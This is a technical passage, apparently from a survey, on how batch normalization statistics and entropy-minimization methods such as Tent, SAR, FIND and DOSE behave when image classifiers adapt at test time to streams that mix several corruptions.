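Domains with equal means can also interfere. If one has variance 1 and the other variance 9, the pooled variance is again 5, and normalization leaves them with standard deviations of 0.45 and 1.34.

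Mixed statistics can still be better than the stored ones. If clear training images had mean 0 and variance 1 in the fog-and-noise channel, the stored statistics would suit the foggy images perfectly but leave the noisy ones with an offset of 4. Pooling reduces the noisy images' offset to 0.89 but gives the foggy images an offset of −0.89. The change in overall accuracy depends on how much each group gains or loses.

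### Sampling error and the wrong target

A foggy image in a mixed batch suffers from two errors. The batch is a finite sample, so its mean differs by chance from the mean of the whole stream. In addition, the mean of the whole stream is the wrong target for a foggy image. If each of $n$ images contributes one independent value, the expected squared distance between the batch mean $\hat\mu$ and the mean of domain $d$ is

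$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{\mu} - m_d)^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + (\mu - m_d)^2$$

In the fog-and-noise example this is $5/n + 4$. The sampling error, $5/n$, falls from 0.63 for 8 images to 0.08 for 64 and 0.005 for 1,024, but the wrong target adds 4 at every batch size.

Isolating the effect of the batch statistics requires a comparison in which only the composition of the batches changes. Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) report one in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*. They trained ResNets on one labeled domain after another. Before each new domain's labels arrived, the network adapted to that domain's unlabeled images with Tent or ROID (Marsden and colleagues). They then tested the network on all domains so far, normalizing each test batch with its own statistics. Averaged over six benchmarks, including CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C,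 the score was 53.9% with mixed batches and 60.9% when each batch held a single domain. For networks that also rehearsed 200 stored images from earlier domains, the scores were 58.0% and 60.7%. The researchers write that statistics from a mixed batch "fit no domain in particular". The model was the same in both tests, so the gaps of 7.0 and 2.7 points come from the statistics alone.

Their ImageNet-C results also show which mixtures lower accuracy the most. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 that stores no images, tested on the newest corruption at severity 5. In the third column, the network normalizes with statistics it collected from that corruption alone while adapting to it, and in the fourth, with the statistics of each mixed test batch.

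| Newest corruption | Corruptions in the test mixture | Own statistics | Mixed-batch statistics | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 2 | 44.7% | 43.7% | 1.0 |
| Impulse noise | 3 | 43.2% | 42.3% | 0.9 |
| Defocus blur | 4 | 28.5% | 20.3% | 8.2 |
| Snow | 8 | 37.3% | 23.8% | 13.5 |
| Fog | 10 | 44.9% | 27.0% | 17.9 |
| Brightness | 11 | 53.9% | 46.6% | 7.3 |
| Contrast | 12 | 29.8% | 10.0% | 19.8 |
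| JPEG compression | 15 | 45.4% | 38.5% | 6.9 |

The mixtures in the first two rows contain only noise corruptions, and mixing causes a loss of about one point. Adding defocus blur raises the loss to 8.2. The variance formula predicts this, since similar corruptions have similar means and add little to the pooled variance. The first two rows also suggest that sampling error is small. The mixed statistics come from a single batch in every row, so an imprecise estimate should have hurt results on the noise images too.

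Beyond that point, the kind of corruption matters more than the number. Contrast loses almost three times as much as brightness, although its mixture has only one more corruption. This is probably because low-contrast images produce activations with little spread, and normalizing with a large pooled variance compresses them further.

Statistics from one wrong corruption can hurt accuracy more than statistics from a mixture. After training up to impulse noise, the same network using its stored statistics classified 0.1% of the defocused images correctly, which is chance level for 1,000 classes. Adapting to the defocused images raised its accuracy to 28.5%.

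### Batch, group and layer normalization compared

Group and layer normalization compute their statistics within each image, so a mixed batch can't distort them. In 2023, Niu and colleagues tested whether this makes adaptation more stable. They measured accuracy when adapting to each corruption separately and when adapting to a mixed stream, using a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, a ResNet-50 with group normalization and a vision transformer (ViT-Base) with layer normalization. The mixed stream contained all 750,000 images, and each result is an average of three runs.

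Niu and colleagues used two adaptation methods, Tent and test-time training. Tent worked on batches of 64 images. Test-time training worked on one image at a time, using 20 altered copies of it, with rotation prediction as the extra task. That task needs its own output branch, so they attached one to the middle of each pretrained network and trained it on ImageNet for ten epochs with the original weights frozen.

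Models with batch normalization were less accurate when they adapted to mixed corruptions than when they adapted to each corruption separately. This held for both Tent and test-time training at both severities, 3 and 5. With group normalization, test-time training did about equally well on separate and mixed corruptions at both severities. The transformer also did about equally well on both with Tent at severity 3. Its results with test-time training varied widely from run to run, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the order of the images.

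| Network | Source model, severity 5 | Separate, severity 5 | Mixed, severity 5 | Source model, severity 3 | Mixed, severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch norm | 18.0% | 42.6% | 2.3% | 39.7% | 41.1% |
| ResNet-50, group norm | 30.6% | 25.1% | 13.4% | 54.0% | 33.1% |
| ViT-Base, layer norm | 29.9% | 47.9% | 16.5% | 53.8% | 70.2% |

The severity 3 results for the transformer are the best evidence for normalization within each image. On the mixed stream, Tent improved the transformer by 16.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for the ResNet-50 with batch normalization. The evidence is weaker at severity 5. The transformer lost 31.4 points to mixing even though it has no batch statistics, and the network with group normalization did worse than its source model even on separate corruptions. Both losses come from collapse, a failure of the updates that also occurs without mixing.

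Tent's updates also cause much of the damage to the batch-normalized network. EATA takes its statistics from the same mixed batches, but it skips uncertain or redundant images and keeps important weights near their source values. It reached 26.8% accuracy at severity 5 and 52.6% at severity 3, so mixed statistics don't by themselves force accuracy down to 2.3%. They may still explain part of the 15.8-point gap between EATA's result at severity 5 and the 42.6% that Tent reaches on separate corruptions.

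Test-time training provides another reason to think that batch statistics don't cause all of the accuracy loss. Its 20 copies come from one image and share its corruption, yet the batch-normalized network still lost accuracy on the mixed stream. Unless the final prediction used statistics gathered over many images, that loss must come from updating the same weights on different corruptions.

The three networks also differ in ways other than normalization. The two ResNet-50s came from different software libraries, and their source models were already 12.6 points apart at severity 5. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that normalization layers are usually tied to particular architectures.

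When each test batch contains a single corruption, batch normalization with re-estimated statistics outperforms group normalization. Schneider and colleagues measured mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and then averages the results (lower is better). A ResNet-50 with group normalization scored 72.4%. The version with batch normalization scored 76.7% with its stored statistics and 62.2% with statistics computed from the test data. Batch normalization loses this advantage when the stream mixes corruptions.

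### What larger batches change

If sampling error were the main problem, larger batches would solve it. Niu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by running Tent with the batch-normalized ResNet-50 on the mixed stream at six batch sizes. The stream contains 750,000 images, so the batch size determines the number of updates.

| Batch size | Updates | Accuracy, severity 3 | Accuracy, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
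| 32 | 23,438 | 20.1% | 0.9% |
| 64 | 11,719 | 40.7% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 5,860 | 46.7% | 4.0% |
| 256 | 2,930 | 49.1% | 8.3% |
| 512 | 1,465 | 49.0% | 12.4% |
| 1,024 | 733 | 47.8% | 16.4% |
| Source model | 0 | 39.8% | 18.0% |
| Separate adaptation, batches of 64 | 782 per domain | 59.0% | 42.6% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that a larger batch gives more accurate statistics. But even with the best batch size, adapting to mixed corruptions trails adapting to each corruption separately by 9.9 points at severity 3 and 26.2 points at severity 5. They take this gap as a reason to prefer networks with group or layer normalization.

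The experiment can't show how much of the improvement comes from better statistics, because the learning rate stayed at 0.00025 for all six batch sizes. Tent averages the entropy over the batch, so its updates don't grow in proportion to batch size, and going from 32 to 1,024 images cuts the number of updates by a factor of 32. Niu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with batch size only for batches smaller than 32. The same rule would have given a learning rate of 0.008 for 1,024 images.

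At severity 5, Tent's updates are harmful, so larger batches help by reducing the number of updates. As batch size grows, accuracy rises from 2.3% to 16.4% but never passes the source model's 18.0%, as one would expect if larger batches mainly limited the damage. Sampling error is too small to explain this rise. With 64 independent values, the standard error of the mean is one eighth of the pooled standard deviation, and in the fog-and-noise example the offset caused by the wrong target is seven times that standard error.

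Niu and colleagues report that accuracy at severity 3 declines when batches exceed 1,024 images. They explain that moderate adaptation helps at this severity, so making too few updates eventually lowers accuracy. In their results, however, accuracy peaks at a batch size of 256 and has already fallen by 1.3 points at 1,024.

A cleaner test would replace the normalization statistics and leave the weights unchanged. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran this test on CIFAR-10-C with one corruption at a time and batches of 32, 128 and 512. Accuracy rose steadily with batch size when only the statistics changed, but Tent's accuracy did not, so batch size affects Tent through more than the quality of the statistics. Neither study reports comparable figures for replacing only the statistics on a mixed stream.

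*SPeaR* (2026), which introduces an adaptation method that blends training and batch statistics, instead kept the number of updates constant across batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256 images on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. An equal blend gave the lowest error at every batch size. If the training statistics served only to reduce sampling error, their best share should shrink as batches grow. In the formula by Schneider and colleagues with $N = 16$, that share falls from 80% for four images to 6% for 256. The training statistics therefore seem to help in some other way as well, although *SPeaR* tested only five blends, spaced 25 percentage points apart.

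Large batches are also impractical because a server would have to wait for enough images to arrive before answering. Maharana and colleagues call reliance on batch size unrealistic at test time. A mixed batch of 1,024 contains about 68 foggy images, more than the 16 to 32 that Schneider and colleagues found sufficient for a single corruption. That is enough to estimate good statistics for fog, but the layer averages the foggy images with all the others, which is why some methods keep several sets of statistics.

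## Separate normalization statistics for different images

If no single mean and variance suits both fog and noise, a batch normalization layer can use different ones for different images without changing the weights. Jiang and colleagues measured how mixed-batch statistics affect accuracy on CrossMix, the stream in which every batch contains several corruptions. On ImageNet-C, these statistics alone reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 25.6% to 18.7%. Tent's accuracy was 18.5%, so the statistics caused nearly all of its loss in that test. But on CIFAR-10-C, using mixed-batch statistics raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.0%.

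The mean activation of a single image depends on its subject as well as its corruption. Averaging over many images removes the influence of the subject, but in a mixed stream it also averages over the different corruptions. Any method that gives each image its own statistics therefore needs a rule for choosing which other images to include in the average.

### One image and a running average

MixNorm, the method by Hu and colleagues, combines each image with a slow running average. Each layer stores a running mean and variance, which start at their training values. When an image arrives, the layer computes the image's own mean $\mu_x$ in each channel and moves the running mean slightly toward it. It also computes a mean $\mu_v$ over two views of the image, the original and a randomly cropped and flipped copy. The image's activations are then centered on a blend $\mu$:

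$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow (1-\tau)\,\mu_{\text{run}} + \tau\mu_x, \qquad \mu = (1-m)\,\mu_{\text{run}} + m\mu_v$$

The variances follow the same formulas. The other images in the batch affect the result only through the running average, so MixNorm works on one image at a time.

Hu and colleagues tested the components separately on CIFAR-10-C with all 15 corruptions mixed. With statistics from the image alone, accuracy was 21.8%, and adding the second view raised it to 31.3%. Accuracy was 49.5% with the training statistics, 61.6% with the running average, and 68.0% with the blend at $m = 0.2$. Most of these runs apparently also updated the affine parameters, which may be why accuracy with the training statistics was below the 56.5% that other studies report for the unadapted network. With the blend, accuracy was 68.0% whether or not the affine parameters were updated.

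The table gives accuracies at severity 5 with batches of 64. The MixNormBN variant uses whole batches to update the running average, and updates it faster when the batches are larger.

| Dataset and stream | Tent | MixNorm | MixNormBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, one corruption at a time | 80.3% | 78.1% | 80.6% |
| CIFAR-10-C, mixed | 67.3% | 68.0% | 69.1% |
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 37.3% | 25.6% | 37.3% |
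| ImageNet-C, mixed | 13.9% | 21.1% | 17.2% |

MixNorm performs best when it changes the training statistics least. For the mixed ImageNet-C stream, Hu and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.000001 and $m$ to 0.05, so after all 50,000 images the training statistics still make up 95% of the running average and 90% of the blend. Accuracy is 3.1 points above the 18.0% that other studies report for an unadapted ResNet-50. MixNormBN updates its running average on this stream at a rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-3/B}$ for a batch of $B$ images. With 64 images the rate is 0.99, so the running average comes almost entirely from the current mixed batch. With one image at a time, the rate is 0.0011 and accuracy is 11.3%, compared with 21.1% for MixNorm. This suggests that on ImageNet-C even a smooth average over the mixture is a worse starting point than the training statistics.

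MixNorm trails Tent by 11.7 points on ImageNet-C when the test stream contains a single type of corruption. In that setting, a large batch gives a good estimate of the normalization statistics, but MixNorm does not use it. Hu and colleagues also used different values of $m$ and $\tau$ for single and mixed streams, so an operator would have to know which kind to expect. They chose the values using Gaussian noise at severity 5, which is one of the test domains.

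*Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) gives a different reason for using a running average. It attributes inaccurate test statistics mainly to test batches containing fewer classes than training batches. A running average adds classes from earlier batches, and the paper adjusts the averaging rate to include a diverse set of them. On a mixed stream, this reduces the error from having too few classes, but the average still settles on the mean of the whole mixture. The shortage of classes is a bigger problem for methods that divide the stream, since the four or so foggy images in a mixed batch can show only about four classes.

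### Several running components

*Un-Mixing Test-Time Normalization Statistics* (Tomar, Vray et al., 2024) introduces UnMix-TNS, which is designed for streams in which neighboring images tend to show the same class, as in video. Each layer stores $K$ components, each with a running mean and variance for every channel. The components start as random variations of the training statistics, spread so that their combined mean and variance match the training values on average.

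For each image, the layer compares the image's vector of channel means with that of every component by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It turns the similarities $s_k$ into weights that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k/0.07}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/0.07}}$$

It then moves a temporary copy of each component toward the image in proportion to its weight and averages all $K$ copies equally:

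$$\hat\mu_k = (1-p_k)\,\mu_k + p_k\,\mu_x, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \hat\mu_k$$

The variance is that of the whole mixture of copies, so it includes the spread of their means. Finally, the batch updates the stored components, and those most similar to an image change most. With $B$ images, of which image $b$ has mean $\mu_b$ and weight $p_{b,k}$ for component $k$, the update is

$$\mu_k \leftarrow \mu_k + \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_b p_{b,k}\,(\mu_b - \mu_k)$$

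with a rate $\eta$ of 0.1 for batches of 64.

For example, a layer might have two channels and two components. One component has adapted to fog, with means of 0 and 3, and the other to noise, with means of 4 and 3. All variances are 1. A foggy image with means of 1 and 3 has a cosine similarity of 0.949 to the fog component and 0.822 to the noise component. Dividing the difference by 0.07 gives 1.81, so the weights are $1/(1+e^{-1.81}) = 0.86$ for fog and 0.14 for noise.

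In the first channel, the temporary copies have means of 0.14 × 0 + 0.86 × 1 = 0.86 and 0.86 × 4 + 0.14 × 1 = 3.58. Their average is 2.22. The table compares this with other ways of using the same two components.

| Statistics used in the first channel | Mean | Standard deviation | Image's mean after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog component alone | 0 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Components weighted 0.86 and 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.71 | +0.25 |
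| UnMix-TNS | 2.22 | 1.69 | −0.72 |
| Both components pooled equally | 2 | 2.24 | −0.45 |

The image is one standard deviation above the average foggy image, so +1.00 is the correct value. UnMix-TNS identifies the image as foggy but still normalizes it with a mean close to the pooled one, because all components are weighted equally in the final average. The image's own statistics always have a total weight of $1/K$, or less than 1% with the 128 components that Tomar and colleagues use on mixed domains.

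This is useful when a batch contains only a few classes, because the average over all components approximates the statistics of a batch with many classes. It doesn't give each corruption its own statistics, and Tomar and colleagues write that they did not design the method primarily for mixed domains.

The mixed-domain tests of UnMix-TNS used streams in which the classes were also correlated in time, so the results are not comparable with those on a fully shuffled stream. Plain batch statistics fail badly on these streams, and UnMix-TNS recovers most of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 58.1% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for batch statistics and 56.5% for the source model. But it remained below the source model on CIFAR-100-C (49.9% compared with 53.5%) and ImageNet-C (15.7% compared with 18.0%).

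Li Combeau and colleagues evaluated the method on test batches with shuffled domains and classes. For networks that stored no earlier images, ROID had an average score of 47.1% with UnMix-TNS and 54.4% with plain statistics from the mixed batches.

### Groups of similar images within a batch

FIND, by Jiang and colleagues, stores nothing but the training statistics. It divides each batch into groups, and it does so again in every batch normalization layer, because early layers respond more to texture and later ones more to content. The procedure in a layer is as follows:

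1. Compute each image's vector of channel means.
2. Find each image's nearest neighbor in the batch by cosine similarity.
3. Link two images if one is the other's nearest neighbor or if both have the same nearest neighbor. Images connected through any chain of links form a group.
4. Compute a mean $\mu_g$ and a variance for each group, and blend them with the training statistics.

The blend for the mean is

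$$\mu = 0.8\,\mu_s + 0.2\,\mu_g$$

where $\mu_s$ is the training mean, and the variances use the same proportions. The number of groups follows from the links, so nobody has to know how many corruptions the stream contains. A variant, FIND*, groups images only in layers where the test statistics differ clearly from the training statistics. It identifies these layers from the first few batches.

The table lists ResNet-50 accuracies on CrossMix at severity 5. α-BN is an earlier method that blends training and batch statistics without forming groups.

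| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 57.4% | 28.6% | 25.6% |
| Mixed batch | 62.0% | 32.1% | 18.7% |
| α-BN | 62.4% | 33.2% | 21.9% |
| FIND | 71.5% | 39.8% | 29.2% |
| FIND* | 70.8% | 40.5% | 30.3% |

FIND beats the source model on all three datasets, but by only 3.6 points on ImageNet-C. Its accuracy depends on how it forms groups. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the nearest-neighbor links with seven standard clustering algorithms, accuracy on ImageNet-C was between 24.7% and 26.7%, about the same as with no adaptation. FIND needs no backward pass, so it used 1.4 GB of memory, compared with 5.6 GB for Tent. It was slower, taking 0.21 seconds in their timing test, compared with 0.17 for Tent and 0.07 for plain batch statistics.

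The groups are too small to use without the training statistics. On CIFAR-100-C, group statistics alone gave 18.9% accuracy, well below the source model. Jiang and colleagues explain that a small group contains too few classes, a problem that *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* also describes for whole batches. The large share of training statistics makes FIND stable, but it limits each layer to correcting only a fifth of the difference between a group's mean and the training mean.

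Some groups also mix corruptions. Every image is grouped with at least one other, so an image whose corruption appears nowhere else in the batch must be grouped with images that have a different corruption. With 15 equally common corruption types and batches of 64, an average of 0.8 types per batch appear in only one image. Images with different corruptions can also be grouped together because their subjects are similar.

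### Training, preview and evaluation

Li Combeau and colleagues tested a more favorable case, in which a method receives each new domain alone before it has to handle a mixture. Their example is a classifier that starts receiving unlabeled pictures from a new camera while pictures from older cameras keep coming. They call the setup continual learning with domain preview. After the network trains on one labeled domain, a test-time adaptation method can adapt it to unlabeled preview images from the next. For evaluation, the network classifies a shuffled mixture of images from the preview domain and all the domains it has trained on. The labels for the preview domain then arrive, and the cycle starts again. For ImageNet-C, each domain has 25,000 training images, 20,000 preview images and 5,000 evaluation images. Four of the six benchmarks use corruptions, and the domains in the other two differ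 in artistic style or in the kinds of object within each class.

The study uses two protocols for the normalization statistics during evaluation. In the test-batch protocol, each image's statistics come from its evaluation batch, which mixes domains. This is how Tent normally works. In the batch-independent protocol, the network uses only statistics collected before the evaluation, so the other images in a batch don't affect a prediction. This protocol suits a server that has to answer single requests, and it prevents a method from gaining accuracy by adapting to the evaluation images.

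The obvious approach is to adapt during the preview and then use the adapted network for every image. Li Combeau and colleagues call this the naive combination. In the batch-independent protocol, it normalizes images from every domain with the preview domain's statistics.

### Inferring the domain of an image

Li Combeau and colleagues propose DOSE, which estimates which domain each image comes from and chooses the normalization statistics accordingly. It passes each image $x$ through a frozen copy of the original network's first block, then forms a vector $s(x)$ from the mean and log variance of each channel in both the image and the block's output. Blur, noise and low contrast change these values even when the subject stays the same. The copy stays frozen because later training would change its activations, so they would no longer match older records.

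During training on a domain, or during its preview, DOSE records the mean $m_{d,j}$ and variance $v_{d,j}$ of each entry $s_j$ over that domain's images. The record takes a few kilobytes. For a test image, DOSE treats the entries as independent and normally distributed, which gives domain $d$ the log-likelihood

$$\ell_d(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_j \left[\frac{(s_j(x)-m_{d,j})^2}{v_{d,j}} + \ln v_{d,j}\right] + \text{constant}$$

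With all recorded domains equally likely in advance, the probability of domain $d$ is

$$P(d \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_d(x)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\ell_{d'}(x)}}$$

Let $\lambda$ be the probability of the preview domain. Each batch normalization layer normalizes the image twice and combines the results:

$$y = \lambda\,y_{\text{preview}} + (1-\lambda)\,y_{\text{trained}}$$

The first term uses the preview statistics and the affine parameters that the adaptation method fitted to them. The second uses the original affine parameters and the statistics of the trained domains, weighted by their probabilities. If the network stores no earlier images, DOSE saves the network's normalization statistics after training on each domain, which takes 0.2 MB per domain for a ResNet-50. DOSE also adjusts the classifier's output with an average feature vector for each class, which it builds from predictions on the preview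 images.

The domain estimates are good when domains differ in appearance. On held-out images, the most probable domain was correct for 97% of images in one corruption benchmark, 79% in another, and 66% when the domains were artistic styles. When the domains differed only in the kinds of object within each class, it was correct for 27%, compared with 25% for guessing. In ablation tests, telling DOSE the true domain changed its average score by at most 0.7 points, so wrong estimates had little effect on it.

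### Results with and without separate statistics

The table gives accuracies for ResNets in the batch-independent protocol, averaged over the six benchmarks. The rows for the naive combination and DOSE give medians over up to 18 adaptation methods. The oracle is the naive combination run on single-domain test batches, with normalization statistics computed from each batch. The oracle row covers only Tent and ROID.

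| | Trained domains, no stored images | Preview domain, no stored images | Trained domains, 200 stored images | Preview domain, 200 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.6% | 30.4% | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Naive combination | 39.3% | 56.4% | 42.3% | 55.7% |
| DOSE | 58.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 55.1% |
| Oracle | 64.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 55.9% |

Naive adaptation greatly improves accuracy on the new domain but reduces it on the trained ones. Without stored images, accuracy on the most recently trained domain falls by 27.5 points. DOSE limits that drop to 0.5 points and keeps nearly all of the gain on the preview domain. Averaged over all domains seen so far, the scores without stored images are 43.4% with no adaptation, 41.6% with the naive combination, 55.6% with DOSE and 60.9% with the oracle. With 200 stored images, the scores in the same order are 58.3%, 44.0%, 61.4% and 60.7%.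 DOSE can beat the oracle in this setting because the oracle corrects only the statistics and still uses the adapted affine parameters for every image.

DOSE improves on no adaptation by an average of 7.7 points. Its domain records, separate statistics and class averages account for 3.7 points without any adaptation method, and adding one contributes the other 4.0. In the ablation tests, choosing the single most probable domain instead of weighting the domains changes scores by at most 0.1 points.

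DOSE also leads in the test-batch protocol, outscoring the naive combination by 4.4 points without stored images and by 3.6 points with them.

On ImageNet-C, separate statistics leave much of the problem unsolved. Without stored images, DOSE raises the score from 17.1% to 22.3%, which is 13.7 points below the oracle. The network keeps changing as it trains, so the statistics saved for older domains no longer match its activations. The oracle avoids this mismatch because each of its batches contains a single domain and provides fresh statistics.

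DOSE needs to record each domain's statistics while that domain appears alone, which is impossible in a stream that is mixed from the start. Li Combeau and colleagues tested part of this problem by adding images from trained domains to each preview until they made up half of it. On CIFAR-100-C, DOSE's score fell only from 63.5% to 62.6%, still well above the naive combination's 54.4%. On the benchmark with artistic styles, DOSE ended 1.4 points below the naive combination. But in this test the trained domains already had clean statistics, and only the new domain's were contaminated. In a fully mixed stream, a method would have to separate the domains and estimate their statistics at the same time. The roadside server could avoid this by recording one camera's statistics while that camera was in fog.

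### When to keep a batch-normalized network

One objection to all these methods is that networks with group or layer normalization don't need them, and the domain-preview results largely support it. With ViT-B/16, a transformer with layer normalization, the naive combination scored 71.4% without stored images and 73.4% with them, and DOSE added only 0.6 points in each case. On ImageNet-C, the unadapted transformer scored 50.7% without stored images, far above the 22.3% of a ResNet-50 with DOSE. The networks also differ in size and pretraining, so layer normalization can't explain the whole gap, but an operator free to choose between them would choose the transformer.

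One reason to keep the ResNet is speed. On a single RTX A4500 graphics card, ResNet-50 with DOSE classified 840 ImageNet-C images per second, compared with 260 for ViT-B/16 with DOSE. If 500 roadside cameras each sent one picture per second, the ResNet would need one card and the transformer two. A small device inside the camera might be fast enough only for the ResNet. With ResNet-50, however, DOSE takes about 1.5 times as long per image as the naive combination.

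A company that receives a trained network without its training data can't simply replace the normalization layers, because the other weights were fitted to them. As a compromise, Li Combeau and colleagues inserted group normalization before every batch normalization layer and continued training on the labeled domains. This raised the score without adaptation from 43.4% to 50.2% when no images were stored, but lowered it from 58.3% to 56.8% when images were stored. The original networks with DOSE scored higher in both cases.

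Some transformers also use batch normalization. EfficientViT, which is designed for speed, uses it in place of layer normalization. On CrossMix with ImageNet-C, mixed-batch statistics reduced EfficientViT's accuracy from 26.1% to 20.1%, and FIND raised it to 29.2%.

Separate statistics can't repair damage to the weights that all images share. When the network stores no images, DOSE applies the changes an adaptation method makes outside batch normalization to every image. On CIFAR-100-C, DOSE with ViT-B/16 and CoTTA scored 62.6 points below the unadapted network, although the transformer has no batch statistics to corrupt.

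## How entropy minimization collapses on a mixed stream and how it is stabilized

Group and layer normalization don't protect a network from harmful updates to its affine parameters. On a mixed stream at severity 5, Tent causes both the group-normalized ResNet-50 and the layer-normalized ViT-Base to collapse. Its updates lower the ResNet's accuracy from 30.6% to 13.4% and the transformer's from 29.9% to 16.5%.

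### The course of a collapse

Niu and colleagues recorded the predictions and gradients of the group-normalized ResNet-50 while Tent adapted it to Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the predictions stayed spread over many classes and the gradient's size stayed stable. At severity 5, the gradient grew at first, then rose sharply as one class came to dominate the predictions, and then fell to almost zero. That class began to dominate after about 120 batches, or 7,680 images.

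An example with two classes, A and B, shows why these events follow one another. Let $z$ be the score of class A minus the score of class B, so that the probability of A is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose that Tent can change only one number, an offset $b$ that raises $z$ by the same amount for every image. The derivative of the entropy with respect to $b$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$, so a gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ is

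$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha\,\overline{z\,p(1-p)}$$

where the bar denotes the average over the batch. Images that lean toward A push the offset up, and images that lean toward B push it down. If equally many images lean each way by the same amount, the pushes cancel. The table gives the pushes after a small bias of 0.2 toward A has entered the model.

| Original lean of the images | Push from images leaning to A | Push from images leaning to B | Average push |
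|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain, $z = \pm 0.5$ | +0.155 | −0.073 | +0.041 |
| Confident, $z = \pm 3$ | +0.120 | −0.151 | −0.015 |

Images with confident predictions correct the bias and those with uncertain predictions increase it, because the push is strongest at $z = 1.54$, where the favored class has a probability of 0.82, and weakens on either side. A severe corruption makes most predictions uncertain, so a small bias grows. Once the model favors A for every image, the pushes all point the same way and the average gradient increases. It then shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, and at $z = 10$ the push is only 0.0005. By then the entropy is close to zero, its minimum, and almost no gradient remains to reverse the bias.

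In a real network, the bias exists before adaptation starts. Niu and colleagues measured it on the features, the vector of numbers that the network passes to its final classifier. They averaged the features of many images from different classes and had the classifier label this average, or centroid. An unbiased model should find the centroid maximally uncertain. Their measure, called inequity, is the shortfall from that maximum:

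$$I = \ln C - H(p')$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes and $p'$ is the prediction for the centroid. With three classes and a prediction of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.802 and the inequity is 1.099 − 0.802 = 0.297.

In the unadapted models, inequity increased with the severity of the corruption, and in most cases it was toward the class that the model later collapsed into. On fog, for example, the centroid of the group-normalized network leaned toward class 974, and Tent collapsed into that class. On snow, however, the transformer leaned toward class 917 but collapsed into class 562.

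Correcting the initial bias can prevent the collapse. Niu and colleagues tested this on images corrupted with Gaussian noise and sorted by class. They took six steps to reduce inequity and a related measure, redundancy, then ran Tent unchanged. Tent's accuracy on the group-normalized network rose from 2.6% to 33.5%.

### How SAR limits harmful updates

SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization) is designed to keep large, misleading gradients out of the updates. Clipping gradients, the obvious way to do this, requires a size limit that depends on the network and the corruption. When Niu and colleagues tried clipping on shot noise, small limits barely improved on the unadapted transformer and large ones did not stop the collapse.

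SAR filters by entropy instead, because its range is known in advance. An image with entropy $E(x)$ contributes to the update only if

$$E(x) < E_0 = 0.4 \ln C$$

With 1,000 classes the threshold is 2.76, the entropy of a prediction spread evenly over 16 classes. In a timing test on Gaussian noise at severity 5, only 12,710 of 50,000 images had entropy below it. SAR still returns a prediction for every image.

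The filter removes uncertain images, many of which have large gradients. Some confident images also have large gradients, and they remain. To make the model less sensitive to them, SAR looks for weights in a flat region of the loss, where a sudden step changes the entropy little. It minimizes the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights $\Theta$:

$$E^{SA}(x;\Theta) = \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} E(x;\Theta+\epsilon)$$

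Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so SAR approximates the entropy by a straight line. With $g = \nabla_\Theta E(x;\Theta)$,

$$E(x;\Theta+\epsilon) \approx E(x;\Theta) + \epsilon^\top g$$

Only the second term depends on $\epsilon$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most $\rho\|g\|_2$, and it reaches that value when $\epsilon$ points along the gradient:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

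A gradient of (3, 4) has length 5, so with the default $\rho = 0.05$ the perturbation is (0.03, 0.04). Substituting $\hat\epsilon$ into the linear approximation gives $E^{SA} \approx E + \rho\|g\|_2$, so SAR in effect also penalizes the length of the gradient.

An update takes two backward passes. The first gives $g$, from which SAR computes $\hat\epsilon$. SAR then moves the weights to $\Theta + \hat\epsilon$, computes the gradient there, returns to $\Theta$ and applies that second gradient. This ignores how $\hat\epsilon$ changes with $\Theta$, which would require second derivatives to compute. Because SAR skips so many images, the extra pass adds little time. On 50,000 images with the group-normalized ResNet-50, SAR took 115 seconds and Tent took 110.

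SAR also resets the model if it collapses anyway. It keeps a running average of the entropy, with a weight of 0.9 on the old value, and restores the source parameters when the average falls below 0.2. A prediction of 95% for one class and 5% for another has an entropy of 0.199, so the rule is suitable only if a working model is rarely that confident on average on corrupted images.

Niu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on the mixed stream at severity 5.

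| Update rule | ResNet-50, group norm | ViT-Base, layer norm |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization alone (Tent) | 13.4% | 16.5% |
| With the entropy threshold | 38.1% | 55.2% |
| With the threshold and the sharpness term | 38.2% | 57.1% |
| With the reset rule as well | 38.2% | 57.1% |

The threshold accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The sharpness term adds 0.1 points for the ResNet and 1.9 for the transformer, and the reset rule adds nothing. Both help more in other settings. With one image per batch, the sharpness term raised the transformer's average accuracy from 50.5% to 55.7%. When images arrived sorted by class, the reset rule raised the transformer's accuracy on snow from 19.7% to 49.1%.

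SAR also freezes the normalization parameters of the network's top layers, and the ablation does not test this separately. But EATA, an earlier method with the same threshold, updates all the normalization layers and reached 38.1% and 55.7% on the mixed stream, so freezing the top layers probably explains little of SAR's gain.

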